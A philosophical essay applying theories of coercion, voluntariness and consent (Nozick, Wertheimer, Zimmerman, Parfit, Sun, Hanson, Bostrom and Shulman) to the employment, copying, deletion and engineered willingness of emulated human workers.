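Robert Nozick set the terms of the modern debate in his essay "Coercion" (1969). Roughly, one person coerces another by credibly announcing that he will make one of her choices worse, so that she avoids it at least partly for that reason. If a bookkeeper would have done the accounts anyway because she loves the work, the firm may have threatened her, but it has not coerced her. "Worse" means worse than in the normal or expected course of events, and "expected" can refer to what people predict, as when they expect rain, or to what ought to happen, as when they expect guests to behave.

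In Nozick's slave case, an owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs a certain task. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* distinguishes the statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, from the moral baseline, which is what morality requires. The owner's proposal is an offer by the statistical baseline, because it improves on the usual beating, but a threat by the moral baseline, because he may not beat the slave or own him in the first place. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one, so the proposal counts as a threat.

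The rule can also favour the statistical baseline. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands that the addict also do a disagreeable task. Morally, the dealer should supply no drugs. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the dealer's demand is also a threat.

The firm is therefore threatening a worker who wants to go on running if, on at least one of the two baselines, she would run without the job. Her wish to run without working is not enough by itself to make the proposal a threat. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to set the baseline in every case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that many workers would like to be paid for nothing, so on his view an employer who threatened to fire shirkers would be coercing them.

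Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) uses the moral baseline and adds a second condition. A proposal coerces someone if the proposer indicates that refusing will leave her worse off than she ought to be, usually because he will violate her rights, and if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Whether she has a reasonable choice depends on what is demanded as well as what is threatened. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, yet could reasonably refuse to commit murder. Similarly, a bookkeeper who faces deletion may have no reasonable choice but to do the accounts, but she may still be obliged to refuse if the firm demands that she torture other copies.

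### Five workers

Suppose that in the first three cases one firm made the worker, owns her computer and employs her, while in the last two she can take her file elsewhere. She is paid $10 in every case. Hosts routinely stop running anyone who earns nothing, so the statistical baseline for an idle worker is being switched off. The moral baseline depends on what her maker owes her.

| Case | Nozick, if her maker owes her no running | Nozick, if her maker owes her continued running | Wertheimer, if her maker owes her no running | Wertheimer, if her maker owes her continued running |
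|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy not yet made | Offer | Offer | Not coerced | Not coerced |
| Work or deletion | Threat if erasing her is a wrong in itself, otherwise offer | Threat | Coerced if erasing her is a wrong in itself | Coerced |
| Work or storage | Offer | Threat | Not coerced | Coerced if the pause is long |
| Free to move, same pay everywhere | Offer | Threat if the employer is her maker | Not coerced | Arguable if the employer is her maker |
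| Separate computing supplier | Offer | Threat if the employer is her maker | Not coerced | Arguable if the employer is her maker |

Before the copy exists, the firm can make its proposal only to the original. If the original declines, she loses nothing that she had or was owed, so the proposal is an offer. This reasoning does not apply once the copy is running, because the baseline for a proposal is the recipient's situation just before she receives it, and by then the copy is a person who could lose her existence by refusing. The copy would not exist without the job, and being created may have benefited her, but that does not show that the job improves on the situation she is in when the firm tells her to work or be switched off.

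Deleting her might breach a duty to keep supplying her with electricity, or only the general duty not to kill. Erasing her only file is more like a landlord shooting a tenant than evicting him, since the firm could store the file or hand it over at little cost. So even someone who denies that makers must keep their copies running can call this proposal a threat. The firm's remaining defence is that erasing one copy among a thousand kills nobody, which is more plausible for a copy made an hour ago than for one who has run for twenty years.

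Generous pay would not turn the threat into an offer. Suppose the firm owes her free running and proposes to delete her unless she works for $100. She may prefer the job, which leaves her $90 to spend, to running idle, and she prefers both to deletion. Hillel Steiner called a proposal with that order of preferences a "throffer", a mixture of threat and offer. *Coercive Offers* rejects Steiner's scheme because he defines an offer as something the recipient would prefer to accept, and people often make unattractive offers, but the ordering is still useful here. The encyclopedia counts throffers as threats because refusing leaves the recipient worse off than she would normally be, however good the reward for accepting.

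If the worker would be stored rather than deleted, switching her off doesn't kill her, and whether the proposal is a threat depends entirely on whether the maker must keep her running. If it must, whether the threat is coercive still depends on how bad the pause would be. Zimmerman says that coercion requires refusing to be considerably worse than complying, so "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" coerces nobody. He admits that the threshold is vague. A week's pause is almost as minor as tied shoelaces. A pause with no restart date is nearly as bad as deletion, and a ten-year pause could also be serious if the wage falls from $100 to $10 while she is off.

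A worker who can move to another employer faces a milder proposal, to work for this firm or leave. Firms normally dismiss people who won't work, and they don't owe strangers a job, so the proposal is an offer on both baselines. But if the employer is also her maker, and owes her running whether or not she works, it is making her work for something she is already owed. Nozick's rule then makes the proposal a threat. Wertheimer's second condition is harder to apply, because another job is a reasonable alternative to this one, but she would still have to work, and the maker has taken away her freedom not to.

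When a separate company sells the computing, nobody says "work or be switched off". The employer offers the worker wages, and the supplier offers to run her for a fee. The encyclopedia treats cutting off electricity to customers who refuse to pay as ordinary commerce, normal in both senses, and a computing supplier can claim the same about switching off workers who refuse to pay. A firm might therefore move its servers into another company to turn its threat into two offers. If the firm made the worker and owes her continued running, it still owes her that after the move, and she can send it the supplier's bill. If it owes her nothing, there was no threat to disguise, unless it had been proposing to erase her.

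### What a maker owes

The maker's duty can therefore change the verdict in every case except the one where the copy has not yet been made. Nozick and Wertheimer were writing about people who were not manufactured, so their theories don't specify what that duty is.

The nearest precedent is a parent's duty to a child. A parent who told a small child to work or go hungry could not justify it by saying that he had paid for all the meals so far. But the bookkeeper wakes up as a trained adult, and parents owe less to children who can support themselves. This suggests that her maker has a duty to keep her running until she has a realistic chance of living elsewhere, and to hand over her file when she leaves. That would cost her maker little if the wage is $100, but at $10 she has nothing to spare, so any gap between jobs would leave her unable to pay her running costs, and the duty might never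 end.

A duty to keep her running for life would still have a definite price. At 5 per cent interest, a fund of $200 yields $10 a year, enough to cover a running cost of that amount. A maker who put $200 in her name before switching her on could attach any conditions it liked to the job, because she could refuse and keep running. Few investors would pay for that if competition left them no profit on her work. A law that required it would probably result in far fewer copies, which people who think that being made is good for the copy will count against it. The more modest duty, with a notice period and a right to the file, seems easier to defend. Under that duty, "work or we will delete you" would be a threat, but "work for us or leave" would not.

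### Offers from someone who has blocked the exits

Zimmerman thought it a mistake to make coercion depend on prior rights. Socialists and defenders of capitalism both believed they were arguing about workers' freedom. If coercion depended on rights, they would have to settle everyone's rights before they could say whether anyone was coercing the workers, and by then, Zimmerman asked, "who would care?" This is a problem for the moral baseline here, since anyone who has shown that a maker owes its copies continued running has already shown that withholding it wrongs them. But the verdict on coercion would still matter, because it bears on whether the bookkeeper's contract binds her. According to Kiener, defenders of moralised theories argue that only wrongful pressure can explain why coercion invalidates consent.

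Zimmerman's own theory uses only a morally neutral baseline. He concedes that the slave-owner is making an offer, but calls it coercive. He considers an offer coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer some feasible alternative to her starting position and the person making the offer actively prevents her from having that alternative. The slave would much rather be free, and the owner stops him from leaving.

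He explains the second condition with two factories on an island. The owner of one factory kidnaps a man, abandons him on the beach and offers him a terrible job the next day. The owner of the other factory had no part in the kidnapping, but finds the man first and offers him a job that is just as bad. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the man's misfortune, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

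On this theory, a firm that locks up the only file of an emulated bookkeeper makes a coercive offer if it pays her $10 while other firms would pay $100. If every firm would pay $10, leaving would not raise her pay, so the firm coerces her only if she strongly wants freedom for other reasons, such as choosing her own work.

A maker who leaves the file unlocked differs from both factory owners. Unlike the innocent owner, it put her on the beach, but it did not take her from anywhere better, because she had never been anywhere else. She would certainly have preferred to start life with $200, but it is unclear whether the maker *prevented* this or merely failed to provide it. Zimmerman left the same sort of question open when he discussed steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, who tried to buy their plant and could not raise the capital. He wrote that if withholding capital counts as prevention, one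 condition for coercion is satisfied, and if it counts as not helping, the wage offers are at most exploitative. For a maker, this seems hard to decide without asking what it owed her, which is the moral question Zimmerman wanted to avoid.

Zimmerman's treatment of competitive markets is more useful for the worker who can move between firms. If one firm withdraws its offer of $10, she can get the same offer from 99 others, so the firm has not narrowed her choices. The result may differ if the comparison is with an economy where no firm offers the current market wage, copying is limited and pay is $15. If employers have lobbied against the limits, they are preventing workers from having something better, much as Zimmerman's capitalists do when they break unions. If willing clans undercut every attempt at a limit, the employers may have prevented nothing. A firm that would lose $500 a year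 by paying $15 on its own also has an excuse, because Zimmerman counts the proposer's costs against the feasibility of an alternative when the proposer merely fails to provide it, but not when the proposer actively prevents the worker from having it.

With emulations, the wage can affect whether a worker exists, which Zimmerman did not have to consider. At $15, more than half of the 10,000 workers would have no job or would never have existed. Each worker can say she would strongly prefer $15, but most of them could not have had it. An alternative in which owners give up part of their $100,000 avoids this objection for the people already running.

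Zimmerman's theory also covers the computing supplier. In his example, someone who quietly corners the market in penicillin and charges an infected man an outrageous price coerces him, while someone who has the only supply by accident and charges the same price exploits him without coercing him. A company that bought up every rival host before raising its price would be coercing its customers. An ordinary price rise from $10 to $11 would not count if they could still pay $10 elsewhere. Some philosophers think "coercive offer" is a confusing name for such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion lies in whatever prevents someone from going elsewhere, such as the bookkeeper's locked server, and that the dispute may be more verbal than real.

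### Pressure from property law

In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, the legal scholar Hale (1923) argued that coercion is present throughout an ordinary market economy. A hungry man surrounded by food cannot eat it without the owners' permission, because the state will use force to protect their property. He gets permission by paying, and gets the money by doing what some employer wants. The state's force therefore backs the employer's terms, even if the employer threatens nobody. Hale did not conclude that all such pressure is wrong, and he thought workers also put pressure on employers by withholding their labour.

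His argument fits emulations even better than it fits biological workers. A person without property might still find somewhere to sleep outdoors, whereas an emulation exists only on hardware that someone owns. The pressure is also far more one-sided. When the wage is $10, the last worker adds $10 of output and costs $10, so if she refuses the job, the firm loses nothing and she loses the pay that keeps her running. This advantage does not by itself let the firm set her pay. Joan McGregor, who equates coercion in markets with superior bargaining power, requires the weaker party to depend on the stronger, for instance because there is nobody else to deal with. A worker with 99 other firms to choose from depends on employers in general, not on any one of them.

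*Are Markets Coercive?*, a blog post that introduces a 2026 paper of the same name, argues that Hale's reasoning proves too much. If enforcing property rights makes owners coercive, then enforcing rights over one's own body makes a person coercive when he refuses to give a kidney to a dying patient. Hale could accept this and call the refusal *justified* coercion, but then calling something coercive would no longer be much of a criticism. The kidney comparison is also less decisive for emulations, because the emulated worker wants to stay on the machine that serves as her own body, whereas the patient wants part of someone else's. Her claim to her body and the owner's claim to his property concern the same object, and the comparison does not show which claim should prevail.

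### Free to leave one at a time

The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked whether workers must sell their labour if any of them could save up and start a small business. In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), he imagined ten people in a locked room with one key. Any of them may use the key, but only the first to do so can leave. Each is free to leave if nobody else is trying to, but they are not free to leave together. Cohen thought workers were similarly free to leave their class as individuals but collectively unfree to do so.

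An emulated worker can stop working once she has saved $200, because interest at 5 per cent would then pay her $10 running cost. On a wage of $10 she can never save that much. It takes her about 95 years on $10.10 and about 23 on $15. She would need less if she ran more slowly and cheaply in retirement. So at any wage above $10, each worker could eventually stop working, but they could not all stop. The interest comes out of what other people produce, and if all 10,000 lived on their savings there would be no output to pay it.

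This argument is a good reply to an employer who points to one retired bookkeeper and says that the rest must be working by choice. It is weaker as an accusation of coercion, because it can hold even if nobody locked the room.

### Voluntary because nobody did wrong?

Nozick answered arguments of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined 26 women and 26 men, with each sex agreeing on how to rank the other by desirability. The top-ranked pair marry, then the next pair, until the last man and the last woman must marry each other or stay single. Nozick argued that they still marry voluntarily, despite their poor options, because everyone before them had a right to choose as they did. He said the same of a worker who must work or starve. In his view, other people's actions make the worker's choice involuntary only if they had no right to act that way, and facts of nature never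 make it involuntary.

The argument is stronger than it may look, because without something like it, anyone with unattractive options could complain that other people's freedom had made his own choices involuntary. But it requires everyone whose actions limited the worker's options to have acted within their rights, and for an emulated worker that includes whoever scanned the original and whoever made the copy. If someone copied her without permission, or her maker owed it to her to keep her running and refused, Nozick's own test no longer shows that she works voluntarily. Zimmerman found it curious that Nozick made coercion depend on rights at all in the book, since his 1969 essay had also allowed coercion to be judged against what normally happens.

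Serena Olsaretti rejects Nozick's test in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004). Whether other people acted within their rights determines whether they wronged the worker, but it doesn't change what else she could have done. On Olsaretti's view, a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it *because* she has no acceptable alternative, whether that is due to someone's wrongdoing, the market or the weather. This seems a better account than Nozick's, because a worker who takes a job to avoid being switched off is under the same pressure whether or not the people who set her options had a right to do so.

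What counts as acceptable should not depend on the worker's tastes. Kiener reports that Olsaretti's account of coercion uses an objective list of needs to judge whether a threat leaves someone unacceptably worse off, and continued existence would presumably be on that list. But whether a choice is voluntary also depends on why the worker makes it, so workers with the same options can differ. Suppose two bookkeepers accept the same $10 job when the alternative is being switched off. If one would have done the work even with $200 in the bank, she chooses it voluntarily. If the other takes it only to stay running, her choice is not voluntary, even if she can pick freely among 100 firms and none of them has threatened her.

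Her employer might accept all this and still hold her to the contract. A patient who agrees to an operation only because he would die without it is not choosing voluntarily in Olsaretti's sense, yet the surgeon may still rely on his consent. That would change if the surgeon had caused the illness.

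## Whether a person can consent on behalf of their copies

When one person agrees to a job and her copy does it, the copy is in a position close to that of a patient whose twin signed the consent form. A surgeon can't rely on the twin's signature to operate on a patient who is awake and objecting, although he can rely on the patient's own consent even when the patient had no other way to stay alive.

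Suppose a bookkeeper agrees on Monday, for a fee, to let a firm make 1,000 copies of her overnight. Each copy will work unpaid for one subjective day, and the firm will then delete it. On Tuesday morning, one copy refuses to finish the accounts, and she doesn't want the firm to delete her that evening. The manager shows her the contract, which she remembers signing.

At the prices used so far, running 1,000 copies for a day costs about $27. If bookkeepers earn $100 a year, the day's work is worth $274, which leaves $247 for the firm and the original to divide. If they earn $10 a year, the work is worth about what the copies cost to run, so there is nothing to divide. The original can therefore take a share of any profit in return for agreeing to the deal, while the copies who do the work get none of it.

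### Whose consent has to be valid

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, bioethicists usually call consent valid when the person giving it has the capacity to decide, has enough information and acts voluntarily. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, argues that consent must also be revocable, at least when acting without it would be a serious wrong against someone's body. In medicine, these conditions normally all apply to one person, because the patient who consents is also the one treated. In the bookkeeper's case, they could apply to her, to her copies or to both.

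The bookkeeper is a competent adult on Monday, and so is every copy on Tuesday, so they all have the capacity to consent. It is harder to establish that her consent is informed. She knows the accounts well, but no original can remember being the copy who ends. If she has made this deal a hundred times, she remembers a hundred quiet evenings at home. Slate Star Codex describes an employer who sends the original on holiday every day and works a thousand fresh copies for twenty-four hours. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays, so its memories are a very misleading guide to the day ahead.

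She could learn more by paying about 3 cents to run a trial copy and interviewing it late in the day. But Sun points out that people can also be ignorant about themselves. Someone who tries on a dress may know everything about it and still be unable to reliably promise to wear it, unaltered, in a year, because her body or taste may change. A night is much shorter than a year, but the bookkeeper's wishes may still change overnight, because she goes to bed with a future and 612 wakes with less than a day left.

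Voluntariness can also differ between the original and her copy. The original may be under no pressure when she agrees, while her copy faces a choice between work and deletion. The original can call off the deal until the copies start, but after that each copy is the one with work to withdraw from.

### Why the agreement might bind her

The case for holding 612 to the contract is stronger than the comparison with a twin suggests. Someone who promises on Monday to help a friend move house is still bound by the promise on Tuesday. She remembers making it, she still has the values that led her to make it, and her present state of mind grew out of Monday's. Copy 612 is connected to the woman who signed in all these ways, just as the woman at home is, whereas a twin would not remember signing.

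She also knew when she signed that 1,000 of the 1,001 people who would remember Monday's meeting would wake up at the firm. If she had woken at home, she would presumably have kept the fee without complaint, so her refusal looks like that of a gambler who would have taken the winnings but disputes the loss.

Hanson argued similarly in 1994 that falling wealth per copy would not be bad from the copies' own point of view, because their choice shows that they prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one. He compared them to parents who would rather have children than leisure. But parents bear much of the hardship of that choice themselves, while the bookkeeper bears none of it unless her life and her copies' lives count as one.

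### Two successors are two people

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the standard test for that assumption. Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body. Both people who wake up remember his life and have his character, but they are different people, since one could go to prison while the other went free. They can't both be Parfit, because then they would be the same person, and there is no good reason to say that only one of them is.

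At most one of the 1,001 successors can be the woman who signed on Monday. If any of them is, the obvious candidate is the one at home with her fee. Strictly speaking, then, someone else signed on behalf of copy 612.

Parfit, however, concluded that what matters in survival is that someone will continue one's memories, intentions and character, not that this person will be identical to oneself. Both successors in his example meet that condition. A defender of the contract can similarly argue that an agreement binds everyone who continues the mind that made it, however many people there are.

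But if duties pass to every successor, it's hard to see why assets should not. In Hanson's example, the original keeps her painting, her spouse and her job, and the copy starts from scratch. The bookkeeper's contract likewise gives the fee to one successor, and the work and the deletion to the other thousand. A person can justify a hard day's work to herself because she will be paid for it on Friday. Copy 612 can't justify her work that way, because the contract gives her nothing, and even if the fee were the full $247, an equal split would give her only 25 cents. Parfit also held that we ought not to do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people, so under his theory the bookkeeper has less freedom over her successors than the defender needs.

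The gambler comparison has a similar weakness. In another of Slate Star Codex's examples, thousands of copies pool their retirement savings, and then all but one, chosen at random, disappear. Each of those copies could agree for herself before the draw, and each had a small chance of winning. Copy 612 never had a chance, because the fee already belonged to someone else when she first woke up. If Parfit is right about division, there was probably no fact on Monday about whether she would turn out to be the woman at home, which weakens the reply that she had a chance then.

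### If she is the same person, she has changed her mind

Even if that is all wrong and 612 really is the woman who signed, she can still withdraw her consent. Sun discusses a woman named Jessica who, before a canyon swing, told her boyfriend to push her off the cliff if she couldn't bring herself to jump. At the edge she begged him not to. He pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad. Sun argues that he still wronged her, because her refusal at the edge cancelled her earlier permission.

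On Sun's view, consent that a person tries to make irrevocable is valid, but she can still revoke it. So if 612 is the woman who signed, the firm did nothing wrong by having her work until eleven. If 612 is somebody else, she did not agree on Monday, although she may have agreed by starting work. Either way, the firm has no permission from her after eleven. This is the strongest argument for 612 because it holds whichever account of personal identity is right.

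The philosopher Tom Dougherty, whom Sun criticises, thinks a present refusal normally overrides earlier consent, but not when the person is out of her mind. His example is a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then, in pain and panic, asks the surgeon to stop. Dougherty thinks the surgeon may carry on. A firm could claim that 612 is panicking, but if she calmly explains that she would rather go on living, even Dougherty's view seems to favour her. If she is terrified, she has good reason to be. Stopping 612 by mistake costs at most 27 cents of lost work, and Sun adds that it is much worse to go on without someone's consent than to stop when she would have wanted you to continue.

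Sun's argument covers only bodies. Sun allows that consent about property can be irrevocable, as with a gift, and the firm will say that the computer and the file are property. But Sun values control of the body because the body is where a person's experience meets the rest of the world, and for an emulation that place is the running file.

The firm may still have a claim for its losses. Courts don't usually force an employee who quits to return to work, though they may make her pay damages. Copy 612 owns nothing, but the woman at home has the fee. Hanson suggested that the law could hold a whole clan, meaning all copies of one person, responsible for what any one of them does, with insurance to spread the cost of fines. The firm could then recover its 27 cents from the clan, but it would still have to let 612 stop.

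### Forgetting a party

Hanson expects most emulations to mind deletion less than 612 does. He imagined a copy that is made for a risky venture, fails, runs out of money and faces eviction from its hardware. Some people would call that death. Others would think it little worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk, as "they" would lose only their experiences since the last copying. He expected evolution to favour the relaxed attitude. In the summary of his later book, he writes that emulations see a short-term copy who ends as "a part of them they choose not to remember".

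The obvious objection is that the drinker wakes up the next day, whereas nobody will wake up having been 612. Parfit answered this with the example of sleeping pills that leave a person awake for a while and then wipe out her memory of that time. Near the end of it, nobody will remember what she is thinking, so she is in much the same position as a copy who is about to end while the original lives on. Few people who take such a pill think they are about to die. Hanson's comparison is therefore reasonable for a copy who has run for a day, but much less convincing for one who has run for twenty years.

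But nobody has permission to do something to a person just because she will forget it. If a woman who had taken the pill told a doctor to stop a painful examination, the fact that she would forget it by morning wouldn't entitle him to continue. Hanson's comparison is relevant to how much 612 stands to lose, and she should be the judge of that. His phrase about choosing not to remember also describes only the original's perspective, since 612 is the part the original has chosen not to remember.

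Slate Star Codex remarks that it hardly matters whether the relaxed view is true, since the people who hold it will be the ones who volunteer. That is a good forecast of who will take the job, but it doesn't help a firm with a copy who has stopped holding the view. Whether consent still counts after that kind of selection is a separate problem.

### Ulysses, soldiers, parents and slaves

People do sometimes bind their later selves. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas so that he could hear the Sirens without wrecking his ship. He was protecting himself, and he expected to be grateful afterwards. Chwang, in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009), argues that consent given afterwards can justify what someone did earlier, which Sun denies. In 612's case the dispute hardly matters, because after the deletion there is nobody left whose approval could count. The original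 may say on Wednesday that she doesn't mind, but nobody did anything to her. Chwang also observes that nostalgia can distort approval after the event and wishful thinking can distort it beforehand, which is the risk on Monday.

Sun retells a story of Parfit's that fits the manager's position better. A young nobleman with socialist ideals signs a document leaving his future inheritance to the peasants, and makes his wife promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to in middle age. When he does beg her, she feels loyal to two different men. The manager may feel the same about Monday's bookkeeper and Tuesday's copy. But the manager can telephone the bookkeeper, while the wife can no longer ask the young nobleman. If the bookkeeper says to let 612 go, the contract doesn't prevent it. If she insists on the contract, she is telling the firm to make another woman work and then delete her.

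Military enlistment is a closer legal precedent. Recruits sign up for years, can't simply resign when the fighting starts, and may die. If that is acceptable, binding consent is not absurd. But recruits bind only themselves, are paid, and usually have a good chance of coming home. The bookkeeper's contract is more like enlisting a brother for a mission with no return while staying at home and collecting his pay. Governments also justify binding recruits by the needs of national defence, and a firm that needs its accounts done can't make that argument.

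A copy can have a duty to finish a job if the work is urgent. If a copied surgeon wants to stop halfway through an operation, she probably ought to finish because stopping would endanger her patient. She would have that duty even if nobody had signed an agreement beforehand.

Parents can consent for their children, but this is a weak reason to think the original can consent for her copies. Because nobody can consent to being created, IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay on digital minds, proposes that someone else should consent for them, as parents implicitly do or as an ethics committee could. That person or group must have the new person's best interests in mind, and a bookkeeper with a share of $247 at stake is badly placed to do so. Even an unselfish parent has this authority only because a child can't yet decide, and 612 could decide from the moment she woke up. A parent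 also may agree to an operation that a child needs, but not to unpaid work followed by the child's death.

John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void. We normally leave people's choices about their own lives alone out of respect for their liberty, and someone who sells himself gives up that liberty for good. Mill gave a more general reason in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). People are usually the best judges of their own interests, but not when they decide irrevocably what will be best for them later, before they have any experience of it. This reason applies well to the bookkeeper, since by Tuesday morning 612 has the experience that she lacked.

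A day's service is the rest of 612's life, though it would be only a day for the original, so the contract is closer to slavery than its length suggests. The larger difference from Mill's case is that the bookkeeper signs away other people's liberty and keeps her own. Mill's slave gives away his own liberty, which makes it awkward for a liberal to stop him. Refusing to enforce the bookkeeper's contract doesn't require a liberal to limit what she may do with her own liberty.

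### Monday's agreement as evidence

The agreement can still be evidence of what the copies will accept, even if it gives no permission on their behalf. Nobody can ask the copies before they wake up, but a woman who shared all their memories a few hours earlier is a better guide to their wishes than most parents or doctors ever have. Her agreement may be enough to justify starting the copies and handing them the accounts. It is no longer enough once the firm can ask the copies themselves, just as a doctor who relied on an unconscious patient's earlier wishes should listen to him when he wakes up.

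Sun considers a woman who signs a directive asking for euthanasia if dementia makes her incompetent, but who later, with dementia, wants to go on living. Sun thinks it would be seriously wrong to kill her. Copy 612 has an even stronger claim to have her current wishes respected, because her judgement is unimpaired.

The silence of the other 999 copies is weak evidence of consent if they had no safe way to refuse. If the firm tells each copy at the start that she may stop, and she carries on, she has given her own consent and Monday's contract is hardly needed. The alternative to working must not be immediate deletion, because that would again be a threat. The firm could instead store the files of copies who refuse to work. If all 1,000 refused deletion and the firm had to keep them running, it would pay $10,000 a year for a day's work worth $274 at most, so it would be very careful about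 whom it copied.

The number of refusals is also informative. One refusal among 1,000 copies suggests that something unusual happened to copy 612 that morning. Four hundred would suggest that the bookkeeper was wrong on Monday about what she could accept, and the firm should then stop relying on her word to make copies.

### Copies that nobody agreed to

Some copies would be made without the original's prior agreement. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind-theft, because a thief could torture or enslave the stolen copy, expose her secrets and destroy the value of her clan's investments. In 1994 he suggested that emulations might prefer the security of physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct. He also expects a few to let anyone copy and run them.

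Stealing a copy of someone wrongs both the original, who loses control of her memories and skills, and the copy, who wakes up among strangers who intend to put her to work. Either complaint can exist without the other. If the thief tells the copy the truth and lets her leave, and she chooses to stay and take the job, she has consented to the work, but the original can still complain of the theft. Someone who lets anyone copy her gives up only her own complaint. Her copies can still refuse to work, because only they can consent to it.

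This makes the theft hard to remedy. A court can order the destruction of pirated software, but destroying a stolen copy of a person would kill one of the thief's victims. The original may badly want that, especially if the copy knows her passwords and misses her husband. She can reasonably ask for the thief's profits and for protection of her secrets, but not for the copy to be destroyed.

Hanson thought that many of the first emulations might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, and suggested that they consider giving explicit permission in advance. If a patient left no instructions, scanning his brain might be justified for the same reason as emergency surgery, that he would probably have wanted it. That wouldn't entitle an employer to his work, since the employer can ask for his consent once he wakes up.

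## Whether willingness counts when workers are selected or designed to be willing

A firm that must ask every emulated worker for consent can still choose whom to ask. If it fills 10,000 bookkeeping jobs with copies of the one candidate who liked the terms, all of them may say yes while awake, well informed and free to refuse.

The firm could get a willing workforce in three ways. It could search for people who already accept the terms and copy them. It could shape someone through training and experience, returning to a saved file whenever a trial fails, until it has a version of her who accepts. Or its engineers could edit her file directly so that she wakes up wanting the job. Selection needs no technology beyond copying. Editing would require some understanding of how a brain produces motives, so it would probably become possible last.

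### One person in a million

Suppose the job pays $10 a year, allows no evenings off and ends in deletion. The rarer the people who would take it, the more people a firm must interview to have a 99 per cent chance of finding one:

| Share of people who would accept | Interviews needed | Consent among the 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 7 | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 46,000 | 100% |
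| 1 in a million | about 4.6 million | 100% |

The last column never changes, so someone who surveyed only the workers couldn't tell whether half of humanity would take the job or hardly anyone would. If one person in a million would take it, the firm may hear millions of refusals before one woman accepts, but then only fourteen rounds of doubling turn her into more workers than it needs.

Wages can mislead in the same way. Suppose one person in a million would work for $10 and everyone else would refuse less than $25. If employers hire only those who accept $10, the average worker's lowest acceptable wage is $10, even though the average for the whole population is far less than a cent below $25.

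A worker's consent normally gives an employer permission to employ her and some evidence that the terms are tolerable. Selection doesn't affect the permission. It doesn't alter the worker who accepts, and if she understands the job and can leave it, her unusual tastes are no reason to ignore her answer. Lighthouse keepers' contracts weren't void just because most people would hate the solitude. But few people enjoy solitude, so an employer who needs many lighthouse keepers eventually has to offer better terms. An employer who could copy one contented keeper would never have to, so other people's reluctance would no longer improve the terms for anybody.

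In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that an AI capable of informed consent "should not be used to perform work without its informed consent". They also propose that informed consent "is not reliably sufficient to safeguard the interests of AIs", even those as capable as a human adult. They are particularly concerned about cases where consent is engineered, or where "an unusually compliant individual can copy itself to form an enormous exploited underclass" because there is market demand for such compliance.

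These propositions are about AIs, but the table shows why the second applies equally to emulations. On this view, consent is necessary but may not be enough. Calling the workers exploited requires a separate argument, since a deal isn't unfair merely because the person who accepts it is compliant or has many copies.

Bostrom and Shulman say that designing a mind's motives "is not generally wrong". If a mind can evaluate its own creation, they think its makers should design and treat it so that it will probably approve of having been created. But they also think we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve, particularly to guard against "engineered consent to misery". If engineers make a worker who suffers all day and also make her glad to exist, her gladness is evidence only that their design worked, not that her life is good.

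Even without engineering, a large enough search for willing workers might find someone who is miserable and thinks she deserves it. An inspector would therefore have to check how the workers feel during the day as well as ask whether they are glad to be there.

### Asking until she says yes

A bookkeeper might turn the job down on 99 mornings out of 100 and accept it on the other, when she feels cheerful and keen on bookkeeping. A firm with her file can start 459 copies, give each a slightly different morning and offer them all the job. The chance that at least one accepts is 99 per cent, by the same arithmetic as in the table, and running them all for an hour would cost about 52 cents. The firm can then save a copy who accepts, as she is at that moment, and make its whole workforce from her.

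Each worker then remembers agreeing but not the 450 or so refusals. A salesman who rings every day until he catches a customer in a good mood does something similar, but his customer remembers refusing before and may cancel the next morning. The firm can delete each copy before her mood passes and start another from the saved moment. Sun's condition that consent must be revocable gives little protection to a worker who never runs long enough to change her mind. The copy who said yes can consent for herself while she still means it, but the firm shouldn't treat her answer as consent from 10,000 others unless they also get time to reconsider.

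*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them, making the next generation from the best performers and deleting the rest. Experimenters could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. Employers could select for loyalty in the same way, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the running software. Copies might then agree to be deleted after a limited time, before new experiences could change their values.

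A firm could make workers more willing in small steps. Suppose that whenever it trains 1,000 copies of a worker in different ways, one ends up with a lowest acceptable wage 10 per cent below that of the copy they came from. Nine rounds would then lower that wage from $25 to below $10. Each chosen copy sincerely accepts her own terms, and she differs from the previous one no more than a person might after a bad year. But the firm decides which experiences to build on, and if it deletes the copies it doesn't choose, it ends 8,991 lives. Parents and teachers also shape what people want, but they usually do it for the child's benefit, and they can't discard the children who turn out stubborn.

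### Why self-sacrifice would pay

Shulman's main argument is that competition would favour superorganisms, his term for clans of related emulations who are willing to die for the group's shared aims.

Their first advantage is that they can always work at their best. People have short spells when they are rested and interested in their work. A clan could save one member's file during such a spell, start a fresh copy from it for each short job and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. Copies who care mainly about their own survival would rather escape than be deleted, so their clan can't work this way without guarding them.

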